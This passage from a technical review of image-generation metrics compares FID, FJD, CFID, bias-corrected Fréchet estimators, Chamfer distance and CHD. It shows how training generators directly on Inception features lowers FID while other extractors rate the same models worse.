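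The constant α sets the weight of the inputs. With α = 0, FJD is the same as FID. In the sign example, the flipping model has a distance of 4 with α = 1 and 1 with α = 0.5. DeVries and colleagues recommend choosing α so that the two parts of the vector have the same average length. *Art Creation with Multi-Conditional StyleGANs* (2022) repeats their warning that FJD values are comparable only with the same encoder, reference set and α.

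FJD added little to FID on real translation models. DeVries and colleagues tested several models on four datasets with matched images, and the two scores gave the same ranking on all four. Pix2pix produced the outputs closest to the correct images every time, but neither score ever ranked it first. The researchers think the scores agreed because most models use their inputs in similar ways, so differences in image quality dominate.

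Soloveitchik and colleagues proposed a conditional version, CFID. For each input, it compares the distribution of correct outputs with the distribution of generated ones, and it averages the result over all inputs. With one input feature and one output feature, the formula is

CFID = (m − m′)² + (c − c′)²/v + (s − s′)²

where m is the mean of the correct outputs, c is their covariance with the input, and s is the standard deviation that remains once the input is known. The symbols m′, c′ and s′ are the same quantities for the generated outputs, and v is the variance of the input. The table applies the scores to the sign example, with a third model that ignores the input and picks a sign at random.

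| Model | FD on outputs | FJD with α = 1 | CFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the sign | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks a random sign | 0 | 1.17 | 2 |
| Flips the sign | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Soloveitchik and colleagues tested pix2pix, which was trained on matched images, and MUNIT, which was trained on unmatched ones, on 50,000 photographs of celebrities. MUNIT's faces looked slightly better but had no relation to the inputs. FID ranked MUNIT first, with a score of 37.02 against 41.23 for pix2pix. Conditional FID (CFID), which takes the inputs into account, ranked pix2pix first, with 62.39 against 91.82 for MUNIT.

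CFID also allows for an input having several valid outputs. In a test of turning shoe outlines into photographs, one model produced only black and red shoes. It had a lower average squared error than a model that produced varied colours (153 against 167), but a much worse CFID (45.81 against 26.57). When all the models were trained on paired images, however, CFID and FID usually behaved alike, as FJD and FID had.

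FJD and CFID both require real pairs, so neither can evaluate an unpaired task such as translating horses to zebras. They also use only means and covariances, so they can miss a nonlinear relation between input and output. Suppose the input is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the correct output is its absolute value. The covariance between input and output is zero, and shuffling the outputs leaves it at zero, so both scores are zero for the shuffled set. An MMD with KID's cubic kernel on the joined vectors would detect the shuffling, because it changes one of their third moments.

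CFID also needs large test sets, and Soloveitchik and colleagues found that it requires more samples than FID. It inverts the covariance matrix of the input features, and with Inception features that matrix is invertible only if the test set has more than 2,048 inputs or the evaluator adds a correction.

If no pairs exist, an evaluator can encode the input and the output with one shared network and measure the distance between them. PRISM's similarity between cats and dogs is one example. But this score doesn't compare the output with a correct answer, so an exact copy of the input again gets the best value.

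### Testing what the images are for

Some researchers test whether a translated image supports the same conclusions as a real one. *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining* (2026) studies a stain that pathologists use to measure collagen. It runs the same measuring program on real and virtual stains, and its main score is the error in the share of tissue that collagen covers. The paper also reports FID but treats it as secondary, because realistic images can score well on FID even when they lack the right collagen structure.

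*Virtual 3D H&E Staining from Phase-contrast Back-illumination Interference Tomography* (2026) reports an FID of 60.69 and a KID of 0.0417, and checks the content separately. The researchers use a program to outline the nuclei in the virtual stain, then compare them with nuclei marked by a fluorescent dye in the same piece of tissue. Because the dye shows the true positions, a copy of the input would score well on this comparison only if the program could already find the nuclei in it.

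*Semi-Supervised Virtual Staining via Morphology Preservation and Histopathological Realism Constraints* (2026) tests whether virtual stains preserve the information needed to grade tumours for HER2, a protein that affects the choice of breast cancer treatment. It runs the same grading on the original images as a lower reference point and on real stains as an upper one. A translation that does no better than the original image has added nothing useful.

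These checks cover only what the task measures. A virtual stain with the right total area of collagen could still have it in the wrong places, and an accurate HER2 grade is little evidence about other findings. The measuring program also makes errors. The tumour classifier, for example, was right 80% of the time. Yoshai and Shaked describe their nuclei counts as automated proxies, and say that blinded pathologists would have to judge the images before anyone drew diagnostic conclusions.

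Most of these checks also need the true result for the same tissue. *IMPLICITSTAINER* (2025) attributes the heavy use of FID in virtual staining partly to unpaired datasets, which make it impossible to measure accuracy directly. Its own evaluation uses paired images and checks whether the stained regions are in the right places. Pairs are needed only for testing, so a laboratory could train a program on unpaired images and stain a few extra samples both ways to evaluate it.

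## How the blind spots affect rankings of image generators

By 2026 the best image generators had lower FIDs than real photographs. Researchers can score ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which are not used in training, against the training photographs, just as they score generated images. In April 2026 Yang and colleagues measured an FID of 1.68 for the validation photographs and 0.72 for their own best generators, which make each image in a single pass through a network.

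In the same paper, 17 people cast 2,929 votes on which of two image grids looked more realistic. Each grid had nine pictures from one ImageNet category. Voters preferred real photographs even to the strongest generator in the study, which had an FID of 0.77. The study did not include the generators with an FID of 0.72, but these did much worse than the 0.77 model when other feature extractors replaced Inception.

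### Training directly on the Fréchet distance

These generators scored so well because Yang and colleagues trained them to lower the Fréchet distance directly. Every term in the formula is differentiable, so a program can compute how a small change to each image would change the score. But a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of images, and one training step handles only about a thousand. With 1,024 images and 2,048 features, the estimated covariance shows no variation in more than half of the directions. When the researchers trained a small generator, pMF-B, using only batches of this size, its FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84.

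Their method, FD-loss, combines statistics from many batches with gradients from one:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the real features once. Training needs no real images after that.
2. Generate 50,000 images with the existing model. Compute the average of each feature and of each product of two features, as the starting values of the running averages.
3. At every training step, generate 1,024 new images and compute the same averages for them.
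4. Set each running average to 0.999 times its old value plus 0.001 times the value from the new batch. Together, the running averages give a mean and a covariance.
5. Compute the Fréchet distance to the real statistics and adjust the generator to lower it. The calculation treats the old averages as constants, so it only has to trace the effect of the newest 1,024 images.

With this method, the FID of pMF-B fell from 3.31 to 0.81. FD-loss also made slow generators fast. The diffusion model JiT normally needs 200 passes through its network for each image. With a single pass, its medium-sized version, JiT-L, had an FID of about 292, which FD-loss on Inception features reduced to 0.73.

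### Better on Inception, worse elsewhere

Yang and colleagues then scored the trained generators with other feature extractors. Raw Fréchet distances from different extractors are not comparable. The validation photographs, for example, have a distance of 56.87 from the training set with the extractor ConvNeXt V2 and 0.04 with MAE. The researchers therefore divided each distance by that of the validation photographs:

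FDr = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training)

A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as far from the training photographs as the validation photographs are. The paper averages this ratio over six extractors: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt V2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP 2 and CLIP. Their training differs widely. For example, MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, while CLIP and SigLIP 2 learned to match pictures with captions.

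The table shows four generators before and after training on Inception features alone.

| Generator | Network passes, before and after | FID before | FID after | Average FDr before | Average FDr after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 200, 1 | 3.71 | 0.76 | 15.65 | 22.48 |
| JiT-H | 200, 1 | 1.97 | 0.72 | 7.66 | 10.18 |
| pMF-B | 1, 1 | 3.31 | 0.77 | 13.70 | 10.66 |
| pMF-H | 1, 1 | 2.29 | 0.72 | 6.87 | 4.86 |

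JiT-B improved almost fivefold by FID but got about 44% worse by the average over six extractors. Some of the decline probably comes from cutting 200 passes to one, since the pMF generators always used one pass and improved on both measures. But someone who saw only the FIDs would conclude that the one-pass JiT-B was far better than the original.

The extractor also affects which features a generator learns to match. Yang and colleagues trained copies of pMF-B on different extractors, for half as long as the models in the previous table.

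| Features in the training objective | FID | Average FDr |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 1.64 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP 2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |

Among the five copies that were each trained on a single extractor, the ranking by FID is almost the reverse of the ranking by average FDr. The researchers judged that the copy with the lowest FID did not produce the best pictures, and that the copies trained on newer extractors produced objects with better structure.

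Average FDr can also be gamed, because it includes the extractors that a generator trained on, and a very low ratio on one extractor can offset a high ratio on another. The best pMF-H model trained on three extractors averages 1.89, but its ratio is 0.35 with MAE and 0.46 with Inception, which were both in its training objective, and 5.77 with CLIP, which was not. An average over extractors not used in training would be harder to game. Yang and colleagues do not offer their average as a replacement for human judgement, and they note that it still compares only means and covariances.

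In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the weakness of Inception features more directly. They froze pMF-B and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to all of its images. The noise was plainly visible, yet FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. They also tracked JiT-B while it trained on Inception features. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, its FDr improved by 29.4% when measured with Inception and worsened by 8.5% when measured with CLIP.

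Gao and colleagues' remedy adds a feature extractor that keeps learning. As in a GAN, training alternates between updating the extractor to increase the Fréchet distance between real and generated images and updating the generator to reduce it. The extractor could increase the distance just by multiplying all its features by a constant c, which multiplies the distance by c². To prevent this, Gao and colleagues rescale the features so that those of real images always have mean zero, equal variances and no correlation with one another. Without the rescaling, JiT-B ended with an FID of 10.69.

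Compared with ordinary FD-loss, the full method lowered JiT-B's average FDr over three extractors not used in the training objective from 8.45 to 6.03. On pMF-H the reduction was much smaller, from 2.69 to 2.50.

### How much of a low FID is sampling error

In November 2026 Vashist and colleagues took random subsets of ImageNet's training photographs in place of generated images and scored each one against the whole training set of about 1.2 million. A subset of 10,000 photographs had an FID of 4.13, one of 30,000 had 1.37, and one of 50,000 had 0.85. They conclude that a low FID is not enough to show that a model has learned the whole distribution, because it only requires matching the mean and covariance, which a small set of real images already does.

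The conclusion is sound, but these numbers are better evidence of how sample size affects FID. A random subset comes from the same distribution as the full set, so its distance would be zero with unlimited images, and the entire score is sampling error. Multiplying each FID by the size of its subset gives 41,300, 41,100 and 42,500, so the error is almost inversely proportional to the number of images.

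Sampling error raises the score because the Fréchet distance adds up squared differences. A small sample never has exactly the right mean and covariance, and a mismatch in either direction adds to the total. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this bias for Gaussian features when the real mean and covariance are known. It analyzes the usual plug-in estimate, which puts the sample mean and covariance straight into the formula. In the worst case, the estimate's bias grows as d²/n for d features and n images, while its random variation between samples grows only as √(d/n).

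For d independent features with variance 1 and n images, their formulas give an average bias of about d²/(4n) when the two distributions are identical. That is about 21 for 2,048 features and 50,000 images. Vashist and colleagues measured only 0.85, presumably because Inception features vary little in most directions.

The best generators now have FIDs about as low as this bias allows. When Vashist and colleagues took exactly 50 training photographs from each of the 1,000 categories, the FID was 0.76, close to the 0.72 of the best generators. They also scored what appear to be the same generators with 100,000 images instead of 50,000, and got 0.39. If the bias halves when the number of images doubles, the FID with unlimited images would be about 2 × 0.39 − 0.72 = 0.06. This estimate is rough because the 0.72 and 0.39 come from separate evaluations by two groups. Still, sampling error seems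 to make up most of the 0.72, so a gap of a few hundredths between two such generators gives almost no information about their images.

The same reasoning explains much of why a generator can get a lower FID than real photographs. About 0.8 of the validation photographs' FID of 1.68 is probably sampling error. The remaining 0.9 or so is a real difference from the training photographs, since the validation set is a separate collection with a slightly different mean and covariance. FD-loss adjusts a generator to match the training set's statistics, so the generator can get a lower FID than the validation photographs without making more realistic pictures.

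The bias can change rankings because it depends on the distribution of each generator's features. Suppose that generator A has a true distance of 0.3 and a bias of 40,000/n, where n is the number of images, and generator B has a true distance of 0.5 and a bias of 20,000/n. With 50,000 images, A scores 1.1 and B scores 0.9, so B ranks higher even though its true distance is larger. With 500,000 images, A scores 0.38 and B scores 0.54. Chen and colleagues cite a case that Bińkowski and colleagues constructed, with exactly Gaussian features in 2,048 dimensions, where estimates from 50,000 samples consistently put two distributions in the wrong order.

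### Correcting the estimate

An earlier correction, FID∞, relies on the main part of the bias being a constant a divided by the sample size n, so calculating FID at two sample sizes is enough to remove it. One version splits N images into a third and two thirds, doubles the FID of the larger part and subtracts the FID of the smaller one. The doubled part contributes a bias of 2 × 3a/(2N) = 3a/N, which cancels the 3a/N from the other part. The same idea works on the subsets of real photographs. For sizes of 10,000 and 30,000, the combination is 1.5 × 1.37 − 0.5 × 4.13 = −0.01, almost exactly the true value of zero.

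Chen and colleagues propose two further estimators:

- **VALE** uses more sample sizes and also cancels the smaller parts of the bias, which shrink as 1/n², 1/n³ and so on. Estimates from larger subsets are less noisy, so they get more weight.
- **RTD** avoids the bias almost entirely. It estimates a rough covariance from a small set of images and writes the remaining error as a series of terms, each containing a product of estimated quantities. It then estimates each factor of a product from a different batch of images.

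Separate batches help because the product of two independent, unbiased estimates of a value m averages exactly m², whereas the square of a single estimate averages m² plus the estimate's variance. KID is unbiased for a similar reason.

The table gives each estimate's error for Gaussian features and how the number of images it needs grows with the number of features, d. The last column sets d = 2,048 and ignores constant factors, so it is useful only for comparing the rows.

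| Estimate | Error | Images needed grow as | With 2,048 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | √(d/n) + d²/n | d² | 4.2 million |
| FID∞ | √(d/n) + d³/n² | d^(3/2) | 93,000 |
| VALE, cancelling two terms | √(d/n) + d⁴/n³ | d^(4/3) | 26,000 |
| RTD | √(d/n) | d | 2,048 |

Chen and colleagues proved that no estimator can improve on RTD's rate. They tested the methods on seven ImageNet generators with three extractors, using estimates from 300,000 images as the reference. With 50,000 images, either VALE or RTD had the lowest average error for each extractor. On Inception features, VALE with 10,000 images was about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000. In some settings, the plug-in estimate was still noticeably too high even with 300,000 images.

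The proofs assume Gaussian features, which real extractors do not produce, so the ImageNet tests matter more for practical use. The corrections do not change the definition of the Fréchet distance, so even a perfect estimate would not capture differences in higher moments.

### Fidelity and coverage as separate scores

A generator can fail by making unrealistic images or by leaving out parts of the real data, and FID combines both failures in one number. Precision and recall are a widely used pair of scores meant to separate them. Each real image gets a ball around it in feature space, just large enough to reach its nearest neighbours, and precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the same calculation with the real and generated images swapped.

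Vashist and colleagues show that the balls used to compute precision and recall can be too large. They added increasing noise to 5,000 photographs, in the compressed form that an image model uses, and precision stayed at 1.00 even though the damage was visible. They also constructed two sets of points in the plane. One is the five corners of a regular pentagon, and the other is the centre and five corners of a slightly larger pentagon turned by 36 degrees. Precision and recall are both perfect for this pair, and the Fréchet distance is zero because the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

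Their alternative is the Chamfer distance, long used for comparing three-dimensional shapes, which measures how far each image is from the nearest image in the other set. It gives two scores, and lower is better for both:

- **Chamfer-Fidelity** takes each generated image, finds the closest real image and averages these distances.
- **Chamfer-Coverage** takes each real image, finds the closest generated image and averages these distances.

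For example, suppose half the real data lie at 0 and half at 10. A generator that produces only 0 has a fidelity of 0, because all its outputs match real data, and a coverage of (0 + 10)/2 = 5. A generator that produces 0, 10 and 30 equally often has a fidelity of (0 + 0 + 20)/3 = 6.7 and a coverage of 0. For the two pentagons, the fidelity is about 0.72 and the coverage about 0.66, so both scores detect the difference. Each score is an average over individual images, so a user can also look up which generated images are least realistic and which real images the generator missed.

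The next table gives results for eight generators, with 100,000 images each, so its FIDs are lower than those of the same generators with 50,000 images. The two Chamfer scores and the Fréchet distance in the third column use DINOv2 features.

| Generator | FID | FD on DINOv2 | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-H, FD-loss on Inception | 0.39 | 124.22 | 61.71 | 54.45 |
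| JiT-H, FD-loss on three extractors | 0.43 | 51.90 | 52.75 | 52.51 |
| Priming-L | 0.93 | 88.12 | 60.66 | 54.09 |
| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 213.14 | 68.96 | 57.05 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 1.48 | 138.65 | 61.67 | 54.47 |
| JiT-H, original | 1.65 | 79.93 | 56.58 | 52.65 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 1.92 | 108.55 | 58.00 | 53.91 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318.00 | 76.17 | 62.56 |

StyleGAN-XL is nearly as good as DiT-XL/2 by FID but much worse by both Chamfer scores. Training JiT-H on Inception features lowered its FID from 1.65 to 0.39 but worsened both Chamfer scores, which agrees with what Yang and colleagues found using average FDr.

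Most of this disagreement comes from the feature extractor rather than the distance measure. Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features ranks the eight generators in almost the same order as Chamfer-Fidelity, with only Priming-L and DiT-XL/2 clearly swapped. Chamfer distance on Inception features seems to have the same problem as FID. It gives 10,000 images from iMF-XL/2 a fidelity of 10.50, slightly better than the 10.59 it gives 10,000 real training photographs.

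Chamfer distance also has weaknesses. A generator that had memorised its training photographs would get a perfect fidelity score. Coverage depends on sample size, and fell from 10.57 to 9.56 as the subset of real photographs grew from 10,000 to 50,000. Vashist and colleagues consider this an advantage, since more images do cover the data better, but it also means that coverage is comparable only at equal sample sizes. Both scores also respond weakly to wrong category proportions. When 100 of the 1,000 categories made up 90% of a set of real photographs instead of 10%, FID rose from 0.76 to 26.64, while coverage rose only from 10.09 to 11.14 and fidelity hardly changed.

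### Which fault each remedy repairs

The proposals fix different faults, and none fixes all of them. Another proposal, the Codebook Histogram Distance (CHD) of Jia and colleagues, uses a network that compresses each picture into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096. It compares how often each code, and each pair of neighbouring codes, occurs in the real and generated sets. Image classifiers learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness, whereas these codes must keep enough detail to rebuild the picture.

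| Fault in FID | Remedies | Faults that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only means and covariances | MIND, Chamfer distance, CHD | Results depend on the extractor |
| Depends on Inception features | FDr, the learned extractor in AdvFD, CHD | FDr and AdvFD use only means and covariances |
| Sampling error raises the score | FID∞, VALE, RTD | Same moments and same extractor as before |
| Combines realism and variety | Chamfer distance | Coverage depends on sample size |

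All of these remedies still need both image sets in the same feature space. MIND projects the two sets onto the same random directions. The corrected estimators have this requirement because they estimate the Fréchet distance, which has it too. FDr uses six feature spaces, but in each one a single extractor processes all the images, and FDr averages only the resulting ratios. CHD needs one vocabulary for both sets because the same code would mean something different in another vocabulary.

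Chamfer distance is computed from distances between points in the two sets, so it also assumes that they share coordinates. For example, rotating the points (3, 0) and (−3, 0) by 90° about the origin gives (0, 3) and (0, −3). The shape is the same, but each point is √18, or about 4.24, from its nearest neighbour in the other set, so fidelity and coverage are both 4.24 instead of zero. These newer scores would therefore have been no more useful than FID for the sixteen sets of word vectors. An intrinsic distance such as IMD avoids this problem but ignores position.

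### The case for keeping FID

FID needs only one extractor, while average FDr needs six. After feature extraction, FID took Vashist and colleagues about 26 seconds to compare 100,000 generated images with 100,000 real ones on one graphics processor, and Chamfer distance took about 4 seconds. FID's advantage over Chamfer distance is nearly a decade of published results, but these are comparable only if the protocol is the same. For example, the pMF-H generator has an FID of 2.29 in one 2026 paper, which used 50,000 images, and 1.97 in another, which used 100,000. A corrected estimate would be more accurate, but not directly comparable with the older scores.

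FID also detects large failures reliably. When Vashist and colleagues cut a set of real photographs from 1,000 categories to 500, 250 and 100, FID rose from 0.76 to 7.80, 17.66 and 35.46. Within one family of generators, FID usually agrees with the newer scores. The generator IMM had FIDs of 8.11, 3.67, 2.19 and 1.69 at 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, and both of its Chamfer scores also improved with each increase in steps. The four sizes of iMF and three step counts of DiT-XL/2 also rank in the same order on all three scores. The serious disagreements are in comparisons between generators of different designs, or between one generator before and after training on Inception features.

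FID and KID agree moderately with human ratings of image generators. Jia and colleagues compared several scores with human ratings of ten sets of images, nine from generators and one real. The rank correlation with the ratings was 0.65 for FID, 0.52 for KID, 0.53 for CMMD, 0.78 for a Fréchet distance on DINO features, and 0.87 for CHD. They also report a correlation of 0.77 for FID on a second benchmark with six generators, but the correlation calculated from their printed scores is only about 0.26, because SD-XL, the generator that people liked best, had the second-worst FID. With so few generators, one misranked model can change the correlation a lot.

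FID is a reasonable first check on a new generator, especially for comparing versions of one model. It is a poor way to choose between generators that score below about 1 with 50,000 images, because sampling error dominates at that level. It is also a poor way to judge any generator whose training objective included Inception features.
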